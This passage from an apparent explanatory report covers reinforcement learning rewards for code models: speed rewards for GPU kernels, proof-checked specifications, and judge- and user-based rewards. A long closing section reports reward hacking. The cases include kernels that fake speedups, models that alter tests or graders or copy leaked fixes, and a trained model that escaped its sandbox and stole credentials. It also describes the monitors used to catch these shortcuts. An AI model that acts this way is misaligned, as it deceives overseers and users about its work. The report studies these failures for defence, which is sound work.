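For programming, they tested DeepCoder and Code-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 contest problems. Again the trained models did better when given few attempts, and the starting models caught up when given many. In one block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model for Code-R1 solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model solved one new problem but failed four that the starting model had solved, though a difference that small could be chance.

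Their explanation is that the policy gradient can only reinforce programs the model already writes. A language model has so many possible outputs that it almost never finds a good one unlike what it usually writes. Imitating a stronger model doesn't have this limit, and a Qwen model trained to imitate R1 beat its starting model at every k. Reduced variety explains only part of the narrowing, because the model trained with reinforcement learning still fell behind its starting model at large k when the group made its outputs equally random.

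A weakness of this argument is its reliance on the tests. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass all of a problem's tests by guessing, but AlphaCode's developers found that many programs that had passed after a great many attempts were wrong. The starting model fails more often, so it has more chances for a wrong program to pass. Some of its advantage at large k may therefore come from false positives. Nobody has measured how much, and LiveCodeBench's tests are better than most of those AlphaCode's developers examined.

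Another objection is that Yue's group studied fairly short training runs. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Pass@k rose across many tasks, including some the starting model never solved in any number of attempts they tried. The improvement was largest where the starting model had been weakest, which may be why experiments on familiar mathematics problems didn't show it.

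*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around the limit. The method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, has a teacher guide the model through them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new solutions reliable. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result also supports Yue's explanation of the limit, because the new ideas came from the teacher.

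The evidence on code is more mixed than Yue's results suggest. RLTF raised pass@1000 on APPS, although APPS's weak tests make that gain doubtful. Training with HARDTESTGEN's stricter tests improved pass@10 much more than pass@1, which is the opposite of narrowing, though ten attempts is far fewer than 256. RLEF's larger model, which could revise its programs, kept part of its gain even with 100 responses per problem. Yue and colleagues themselves expected that repeated interaction with an environment might help a model exceed its initial abilities.

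The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less clear on long tasks. If a repository task takes 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about once in seven. Pass@256 would show no new ability on single steps, but on the whole task it would rise from practically zero to practically 100%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the real difference is smaller. Still, training that only makes a model more reliable at short tasks could in this way produce the longer time horizons METR has measured.

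## Rewards beyond passing tests: speed, proof and judged quality

The four tests for `median` check four short lists. A program could pass them and still be far too slow on a long list, fail on a list they don't include, or be too badly written for any project to accept. Developers have therefore tried rewarding measured speed, machine-checked proof and judged quality, usually in addition to correct output.

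### Paying for speed

A speed reward has to check correctness first, because the fastest way to return an answer is to skip the work. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used the formula

S = c × (0.3 + T₀ / T),

where c is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise, T is the program's running time and T₀ is the running time of a baseline program. The ratio T₀ / T is the speedup.

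Suppose candidate D is the baseline and takes 8 milliseconds on a long list. The table shows the rewards for four programs with invented running times, and the advantages GRPO would compute from those rewards.

| Program | Output | Time | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first element | wrong | under 0.01 ms | 0 | −1.13 |
| Sorts with a clumsy method | right | 80 ms | 0.4 | −0.68 |
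| D | right | 8 ms | 1.3 | +0.34 |
| Finds the middle without a full sort | right | 4 ms | 2.3 | +1.47 |

A binary reward would give the last three programs the same score. With a speed reward, the model can keep learning from a task after all its attempts are correct.

Most of this research concerns GPU kernels, small programs that run one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, across the many cores of a graphics processor. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each task supplies working code in PyTorch, the Python library that most researchers use for neural networks, and asks for a faster version. The benchmark compares the outputs on five random inputs, times both programs and reports

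fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct program and a speedup above p) / (number of tasks).

fast₀ is the share of tasks with a correct program, and fast₁ is the share with a correct program that is also faster than PyTorch. In early 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks with one attempt per task. Feedback from running and timing the code raised the best fast₁ on sequences of operations from 36% to 72%.

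Baronio's group trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on 180 of these tasks. The model could revise each kernel several times, and the reward for each attempt included the scores of later attempts, multiplied by 0.4 for each step between them, so a failed draft could be rewarded for leading to a fast program. If a wrong first kernel led to a second that scored 1.3 and a third that scored 2.3, the reward for the first was 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.89.

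On 100 other tasks, training raised the share with a correct kernel from 56% to 82% and the mean speedup from 0.53 to 1.10. These figures use the best result from 16 runs of eight attempts each. In an average run, the trained model's mean speedup was only 0.40, counting tasks without a correct kernel as zero. A version trained on single attempts also reached 82% correct, but its mean speedup was only 0.85, so learning to revise mainly made the kernels faster. When the group also rewarded code that merely compiled or ran, the model began to write kernels that compiled but were wrong.

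### Timing noise and false speedups

A program's running time usually varies between runs because other processes, memory and the processor's clock speed all affect it. KernelBench averages repeated runs, whose times originally varied by less than 3%. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found larger variation when agents worked on kernels for a long time, and used the median instead because a few slow runs barely affect it. Noise in the baseline's time also changes the speedup, so *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) measures the baseline once per task and reuses that figure.

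Careful timing can be very stable. When *KernelShift* (2026) repeatedly timed the same code on an Amazon server processor, the results varied by only 0.2%, whereas repeating the agent's whole attempt changed the overall speedup by 4.5%.

Small timing errors matter more in training than in a benchmark average, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the model writes D four times and the measured speedups are 1.00, 1.02, 0.99 and 1.01, the advantages are −0.45, +1.34, −1.34 and +0.45, so training strongly favours one copy of D over another identical copy.

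False speedups do more harm. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for a kernel that computes ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The model wrote a kernel that recognized the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. This passed the check because KernelBench's test inputs contained no negative numbers, and it registered a 374-fold speedup.

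If a program like this replaced the wrong one in the table above, its reward would be 374.3 and its advantage +1.73. The other three programs would each have an advantage of about −0.57 or −0.58, so training would discourage the program that really is twice as fast as D almost as strongly as the clumsy one.

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) limited this problem by rewarding milestones instead of the raw speedup. A wrong kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel is more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it is also more than 5% faster than `torch.compile`, PyTorch's own optimizing compiler. The 5% margin keeps small timing errors from counting as speedups, and because the reward stops at 3, a false speedup can earn no more than a real one.

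The group trained Seed1.6, a ByteDance model, on 6,000 synthetic tasks, after removing those that closely resembled KernelBench problems. Each timing measurement ran alone on one GPU from a pool of 128 to avoid interference from other jobs. The table gives results on KernelBench, with speedups reported as the geometric mean over correct kernels.

| Model | Correct | Faster than `torch.compile` | Speedup over `torch.compile` |
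|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
| Trained with the raw speedup as reward | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Trained with milestones | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The two rewards produced almost the same number of correct kernels, but the milestone reward produced much faster ones. An early stage of imitating successful rollouts also mattered. When the group skipped it, training collapsed, and the last usable version beat `torch.compile` on only 49.8% of tasks.

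Milestones limit the damage from a false speedup but don't detect it, so the correctness check still has to be strict. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes reported speedups above 1,000 times from kernels that stored their output on the first run and returned it on later ones. Fast kernels also often add numbers in a different order from the reference, so rounding makes their results differ slightly and the check must allow some error. According to *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), a common tolerance of 0.01 lets some incorrect kernels pass.

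### How fast the kernels really are

A speedup also depends on the baseline. Zhang's group found that KernelBench ran PyTorch without TF32, a setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent Nvidia GPUs but slightly less precise. A kernel could therefore look fast just by using a feature that PyTorch users can turn on with one line of code. The group turned TF32 on and added hidden inputs by enlarging, shrinking and negating the original ones.

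The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88 in July 2026, and no model was faster than PyTorch on average. For sequences of operations, the fairer baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden inputs reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85, so most of the inflation there came from a slow baseline rather than cheating.

The 0.88 understates what the model can do. Its kernels beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks, and its average speedup on sequences was 1.63 in a lower-precision format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. The model also couldn't revise its kernels, although it had five independent tries per task. The group didn't test CUDA Agent, whose speedups might also shrink under these checks. The comparison between CUDA Agent's two rewards is more reliable, since Dai and colleagues measured both in the same way.

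A model that writes correct kernels more often than others does not necessarily write faster ones. In *AMDKernelVault* (September 2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on kernels for AMD's GPUs, first by imitation and then with rewards for compiling, correctness and speed. They reported that it wrote a correct kernel at the first attempt for 34.0% of PyTorch tasks, more than any other model they compared, but did not lead consistently on speed.

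Even a real speedup of one operation may barely shorten a program's total running time. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and becomes σ times as fast, the total time falls by the fraction s(1 − 1/σ), a relation known as Amdahl's law. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) uses this law to point out that benchmarks omit the effect on the whole program. A speedup of 1.235 saves 0.6% of the total time if the operation accounts for 3% of it, and 7.6% if it accounts for 40%. Faster code can also use more memory. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more memory than PyTorch did.

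### Search guided by a measured score

Developers can use a measured score to search for one very good program instead of training a general code model. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) treated writing a sorting routine as a game in which each move adds one machine instruction, with rewards for correctness and speed. Its routines sorted some very short lists up to 70% faster than existing routines, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them. For lists of more than 250,000 items, the gain was about 1.7%.

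AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, has language models propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. The models stay the same. One of its discoveries sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training run by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the original training time.

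This kind of search can use a slow and thorough evaluation because engineers can inspect the final program before using it. But its result applies to one problem, while a trained model can apply what it has learned to others.

### Proof for every permitted input

Stricter tests and careful timing still cover only the inputs somebody chose. A proof checker can establish that a program meets a formal specification on every permitted input. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, explain how this works in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Slightly rewritten, their example is a method that finds the largest number in an array:

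```dafny
method Max(xs: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires xs.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < xs.Length ==> xs[j] <= m
```

The `requires` line limits the permitted inputs to non-empty arrays. The `ensures` line specifies that the result m is at least as large as every element. The program sets m to the first element, goes through the array with a counter i, and updates m whenever it reaches a larger element.

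Dafny can't try every array, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that m is at least as large as every element before position i. Dafny then has to establish three facts:

1. The invariant is true when the loop starts.
2. If it is true before one pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards.
3. When the loop ends, i has reached the end of the array, so the invariant implies the `ensures` line.

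Dafny translates these facts into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. It also proves that the loop eventually stops. Verus does the same kind of checking for Rust programs. In Lean, the programmer or model writes out a proof, often with automated tools, and a small trusted program checks every step.

Candidate E could not be proved correct against a complete specification of the median, however many tests it passed. But a correct program can also fail to get a proof, because it lacks a suitable invariant or the solver runs out of time. A reward for proof therefore produces many false negatives, especially early in training.

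The weak point is now the specification. The one for `Max` allows the answer 100 for [3,1,4,1,5], because 100 is larger than every element. The specification `ensures true` allows any answer, so Dafny accepts it for any program that passes its other checks. If a model also writes the specification, it can earn a reward for proof by writing a trivial one, much as CompCoder could earn a reward with a blank program.

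### Rewarding a specification for what it rules out

SpecRL trains a model to write the specification and invariants for an existing program, and rewards it for excluding wrong behaviour. Beforehand, the system runs the program on several inputs and has a language model replace each output with a plausible wrong one. For `Max`, the wrong outputs for [3,1,4,1,5] include 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty array, the correct output of −1 is replaced with 99. A good specification should reject all of these input-output pairs.

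The reward is

0.05 (readable answer) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (Dafny proves it) + 0.50 × (share of wrong pairs rejected),

and a failure at any stage ends the scoring. The specification shown above rejects only one of the four pairs, the one with the answer 3, and earns 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. A specification that drops the `requires` line and adds that the result must be an element of any non-empty array rejects three and earns 0.875. To earn the full 1.0, the model must also specify the result for an empty array. SpecRL gives nothing to answers that alter the program, tell Dafny to assume a fact without proof, or use an empty specification such as `ensures true`.

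Huang and colleagues trained four small Qwen models on 4,389 programs and tested them on 232 longer ones. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters and made eight attempts at each program. ReForm is an earlier method that gives a yes-or-no reward based on whether a specification is at least as strong as a reference.

| Training | Programs Dafny could verify | Wrong pairs rejected |
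|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| ReForm-style reward | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% |

In one example, a method searches a list for a name. The reference specification covered only the case where the method reports a match, and it rejected two of eight wrong pairs. The ReForm-trained model's specification added a condition about the first item and rejected five. This specification was stronger than the reference, so the yes-or-no reward could not go any higher. The SpecRL-trained model's specification described both outcomes for every position and rejected all eight.

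Both parts of the reward are necessary. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the reward for proof raised the share of rejected pairs from 22.2% to 29.4% at one attempt but lowered the share of verified programs below that of imitation alone. The model had learned to write demanding specifications that Dafny could not prove.

Even the best result in the table leaves more than four-fifths of the programs unverified. The wrong pairs are also a finite test suite for specifications, so they can miss errors as any test suite can. More fundamentally, SpecRL compares a specification with the program's actual behavior rather than its intended behavior. For candidate C, a perfect specification by this measure would say that the function returns the upper of the two middle values. Dafny could prove that the function meets this specification, and the specification would reject every other answer,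 even though the behavior it describes is a bug.

People can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a property that every program should have. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's project with its partner Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

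One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This proof is far stronger than a test, but it covers only the stated property and conditions. Candidate C would satisfy a similar guarantee even though it chooses the wrong middle element, because that mistake is not a memory error.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

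Neither a proof nor a test measures whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (METR, 2025) examined this on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of its patches ready to merge. The patches that passed needed an average of 20 to 30 more minutes of human work to fix problems such as missing documentation, too few tests and poor code quality.

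A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the estimate of one half allows for this inconsistency. However, the agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected patches may have needed only small changes.

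Maintainers' verdicts would make a good reward, but people can't review the hundreds of thousands of programs in a training run. Automatic analysers, such as the one in SecureCodeRL, are fast enough, but they find only the faults their rules describe. Developers have therefore turned to language models as judges.

### Grading by rubric and by using the program

*The Verification Horizon* describes several such judges. The first is for web pages, which can run without errors and still look terrible or have buttons that do nothing. The Qwen team gave a language model the page's source code, screenshots and a rubric (a checklist averaging 26 items per task). The items covered function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

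On 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models in a similar order to people, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. But it matched the human verdict in only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two pages. Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides these errors in the ranking, but reinforcement learning depends more on individual comparisons because GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

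A judge given only code and screenshots also can't check what happens when somebody clicks a button. When the team used scores from such judges as the reward, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score without improving the page.

The team's interactive judge uses the page instead. One model reads the task and the page's structure, then plans actions such as clicking a menu or filling in a form. Software carries out these actions in a real browser and records the result, and another model grades the recording and source code against the rubric. Training with this judge as the reward led to higher test scores than training with the static judges, and code length stayed stable.

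The team also used the judge to select training examples. A model wrote four pages for each task and was then trained to imitate the one the judge rated best, which raised its score from 78 to 84 on a benchmark graded by people. But the judge plans all its actions in advance to save time, so it can't follow up on anything unexpected. It also has trouble assessing qualities that people notice at once, such as whether an animation feels smooth.

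### Learning from users' reactions

The person who requested a program knows best what it was for. Users rarely give scores, but their next message often shows what they thought. "No, revert it" is a clear rejection, while moving on to a new request suggests approval. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label the users' reactions. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of user messages were labeled neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

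Removing the parts of responses that users rejected made training worse. A model trained to imitate everything the assistant wrote averaged 41.8% on three versions of SWE-bench, while one trained without the rejected parts averaged 37.2%. Much of a rejected response is still competent code, so the model lost useful examples.

The team had more success with a method called Span-KTO. For each stretch of a session with a clear reaction, it computes

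r = Σₜ [log π(yₜ) − log π₀(yₜ)],

the same log ratio as in the KL penalty, with π₀ standing for a frozen copy of the model from before training. Training raises r for approved work and lowers it for rejected work, relative to a running average. The model imitates neutral stretches as usual. Compared with imitating everything, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal software benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%.

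These users were experienced engineers, and beginners might approve code that the engineers would reject. Even an expert can miss a bug. Someone who tries candidate C on only a few odd-length lists may accept it, and the session would then reward the buggy code. The labels also depend on how a language model interprets short and often ambiguous messages.

### An agent that inspects a whole project

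Judging is hardest when a model writes an entire project from a description. Different solutions may share no internal structure, so tests written for one may not fit another. The Qwen team had an agent turn the description into a checklist, examine and run the code, write its own tests and give an overall score. To measure the agent's accuracy, the team used 104 tasks with existing test suites and up to four finished projects per task.

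Early versions of the agent often read the code without running it, or tested single functions and missed that the project as a whole didn't start. They sometimes fixed a bug before grading, or made excuses for a failed test. With better instructions, the agent picked the project with the best test results on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%, but a still longer list of rules lowered this to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of four models used as the agent with the better instructions, at 70.4%.

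The team then used an agent of this kind to choose examples for a model to imitate. The model scored 11.4 before training, 21.6 after training on 9,139 randomly chosen projects, and 23.5 after training on the same number of highly rated ones. Selection therefore helped, but training on all 19,050 available projects, whatever their rating, worked slightly better, with a score of 24.8.

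## Earning the reward without doing the task

Candidate E passes all four tests for `median` by looking up the four expected answers. If every test used a list of odd length, candidate C would pass too. Both would then be false positives, but C is an attempt to find the median with a mistake that those tests would miss, while E doesn't compute a median at all. Earning a reward without doing the task it was meant to measure, as E does, is called reward hacking.

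*The Verification Horizon* also distinguishes the two by how the model gets its result. Ordinary false positives come from weak tests, while in reward hacking the model exploits something, such as leaked information. The resulting program may still be correct. Suppose a model working on the `median` bug finds the maintainers' fix and copies it, producing candidate D. This program is right for every list, so it would pass any correct test. But training on that rollout teaches the model to look for existing fixes, and new bugs don't have any.

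A model can hack a reward without any sign that it knows users don't want it to. CompCoder, for example, learned to write blank programs through trial and error alone. But the models described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) exploited bugs in METR's scoring code even though, when asked, they disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users didn't want them.

Most shortcuts in coding tasks are of three kinds. A model can fit its code to the tests it can see, as E does. It can alter the tests or the software that runs them, so that broken code passes. Or it can find the answer in its environment, such as in files left over from building the task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides shortcuts into 54 types, some of which only make poor code look better to a judge.

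Opportunities to cheat are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks by asking three leading models to cheat on them. The models succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and on 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. These figures don't show how often a model would cheat without being asked.

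### Why training strengthens a shortcut

A verifier that checks only the final program gives a shortcut the same reward as doing the task. The shortcut often takes less effort. Actually fixing the code may take a hundred steps, any of which can go wrong, while copying an answer takes only a few.

The advantage is greatest on hard tasks. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 5% of its attempts, and the shortcut succeeds 70% of the time however hard the task is. The table compares an easy task with a hard one, using invented success rates and GRPO's formula for a large group of attempts.

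| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that pass | 60% | 1% |
| Shortcuts that pass | 70% | 70% |
| Share of rewarded attempts that are shortcuts | 6% | 79% |
| Average advantage of a shortcut | +0.19 | +3.18 |

Training favors the shortcut only slightly on the easy task but about 16 times as strongly on the hard task, where most of what it reinforces is cheating. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the model already takes the shortcut some of the time. Raising the shortcut's probability from 5% to 95% multiplies it by 19, and the penalty for this is 0.03 at β = 0.01 and 0.29 at β = 0.1, compared with a reward of 1.

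If a task's tests are so faulty that no honest solution can pass, a model can earn the reward only by taking a shortcut. Defective tasks like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified are therefore harmful in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior in its models.

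Models cheat more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) found this across five models, measuring difficulty by how long the models took. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier routes are blocked. But models also cheat when they aren't stuck. In half of Roth's runs where a model cheated, it first did so in the first quarter of the attempt. The researchers had left the answers in the working folder, so a model could come across them while first looking around.

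### Measuring shortcuts during training

The Qwen team looked for seven suspicious behaviors in a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at its training tasks. The team had already cleaned the projects' histories and restricted network access.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
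| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Altering what the tests expect | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last two were associated with above-average success, and the margin was wide only for retrieving a solution. The team concludes that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of the other five.

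That may be right, but these averages can't establish it. If models use shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, attempts that use them will have a low success rate even when the shortcuts work. A shortcut that raises the success rate on hard tasks from 20% to 45% would still fall below the overall rate of 60%. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would reinforce this shortcut anyway. A comparison within each task would settle the question.

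To stop shortcuts that better preparation can't prevent, the team added a monitor that reviews the whole rollout, including commands, opened files and network access. When the monitor detects a suspicious pattern, it penalizes the rollout's tokens. An agent also regularly checks a sample of recent rollouts for new kinds of shortcut and adds the recurring ones to the patterns the monitor checks for.

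In the next table, a clean pass is one that did not trigger the monitor.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Clean passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

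On average, tainted passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% and clean ones rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The paper's introduction credits these results to both the monitor and the judge that filters out faulty tasks, but the figures compare training with and without the monitor.

The model trained without the monitor scores higher on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at test results would choose the wrong model. Without the monitor, the clean pass rate dropped sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate could stay high.

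Not all of the rise in clean passes reflects new skill. Without the monitor, the model probably took shortcuts on some tasks it could have solved without them, and those passes count as tainted. The same monitor is used to penalize shortcuts and to identify clean passes, so any shortcut it can't recognize counts as a clean pass. Independently checking a sample of clean passes would make the 60.53% figure more convincing.

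### How often current models cheat

Outside training, a sealed environment can show whether a model looks for answers even when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Gui blocked the network and removed every trace of later versions. The tasks came from a private collection, so the models couldn't have seen them in a public benchmark.

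Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 searched for the answer anyway. They typically tried to do the task honestly at first and searched once they got stuck, first in the project's history and eventually across the rest of the machine. No model searched on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing label for an image format. Claude Opus 4.8 did inspect the installed software on one task, but that task was to fix a build failure, so Gui counts the inspection as ordinary engineering.

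Gui believes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, since the policy gradient would produce such a habit there, but Gui tested only finished models, so the experiment can't confirm it. The setup may also have encouraged searching, because the models could read files but not edit them and so had little else to try. The study didn't cover any GPT or Qwen models.

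In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models. The test, part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, uses 25 scenarios based on ordinary work, and each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two of Google's November models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the seven lowest all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

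Gray Swan's definition is broader than the one used here because it includes crossing a boundary to reach a goal. For example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. A low rate therefore suggests good conduct in general, but it isn't an estimate of how often a model would exploit a weak test suite.

No single test can estimate how often a model will cheat in general. Roth and colleagues also ran four models on two benchmarks besides their own. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and a model can pass them only by cheating, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, the same models cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most on Roth's own benchmark and least on ImpossibleBench. A developer can't assume that a model that resists one kind of shortcut will resist another.

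### From shortcuts to wider behavior

Reward hacking produces bad code, and several experiments suggest that it can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

The best-known study is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Its researchers trained models in coding environments that the company used for real training. The models that discovered reward hacks there also misbehaved on unrelated tests. This spread of a narrow bad habit into general misbehavior is called emergent misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute followed up with Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used open code and only partly reproduced the effect outside Anthropic's own training.

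Anthropic's study also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that the shortcut is acceptable. The model may still take the shortcut, but it no longer learns to act against its instructions by doing so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the later evidence as showing that this partly helps but can still leave unwanted behavior. Inoculation prompting also does not improve the rewarded code.

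In August 2026 Anthropic published a more extreme experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, in which Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It never made unauthorized attacks before this training. The trained model seemed well behaved when a test had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem.

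The experiment used 80 environments, all chosen for their flaws, and another language model simulated the results of every action. It therefore shows what heavy reward hacking can cause, but not whether a normal training run would have the same effects. The results also support Anthropic's case for its own precautions, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

Højmark's group, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a related tendency it calls reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the group's summary, explains that a model can hack rewards out of habit without considering the grader, and that a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes good behavior is rewarded.

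The two possibilities are hard to tell apart when the grader and the user want the same thing, so the group made them disagree. It trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

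gap = (share of list comprehensions if the grader likes them) − (share if the grader dislikes them).

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. Reading a lot about list comprehensions can't produce a gap, because both copies read about them.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

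The model's honesty changed in a similar way. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then can't finish the task without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

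Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack rewards also widened the gap, from 33 points to 86. A second model trained to hack, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, so the size of the effect depends on the model or on how thoroughly it learned to cheat. The trend in o3 also varied in strength between evaluations, and the versions tested were never released.

Anthropic saw something similar in February 2026 while training its Mythos Preview model with reinforcement learning. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before the habit appeared, and changed the environments responsible. Filtering out the bad rollouts afterwards would not have been enough, because the model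 had already learned from them.

Shortcuts can also spread between agents without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated on their own cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to see, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. If developers train a model on such a team's rollouts, many of the rewarded examples could come from one agent's shortcut.

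### Defences

Hidden tests, which Gehring's group used, are the simplest defence against programs like E. But they can't detect a copied fix, because a correct program passes them however the model obtained it. They also have to stay hidden. Roth's benchmark left the hidden tests and the reference solution where the agents could find them, and every model read them in some runs. Telling agents that only the visible tests count encourages cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments with that instruction, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

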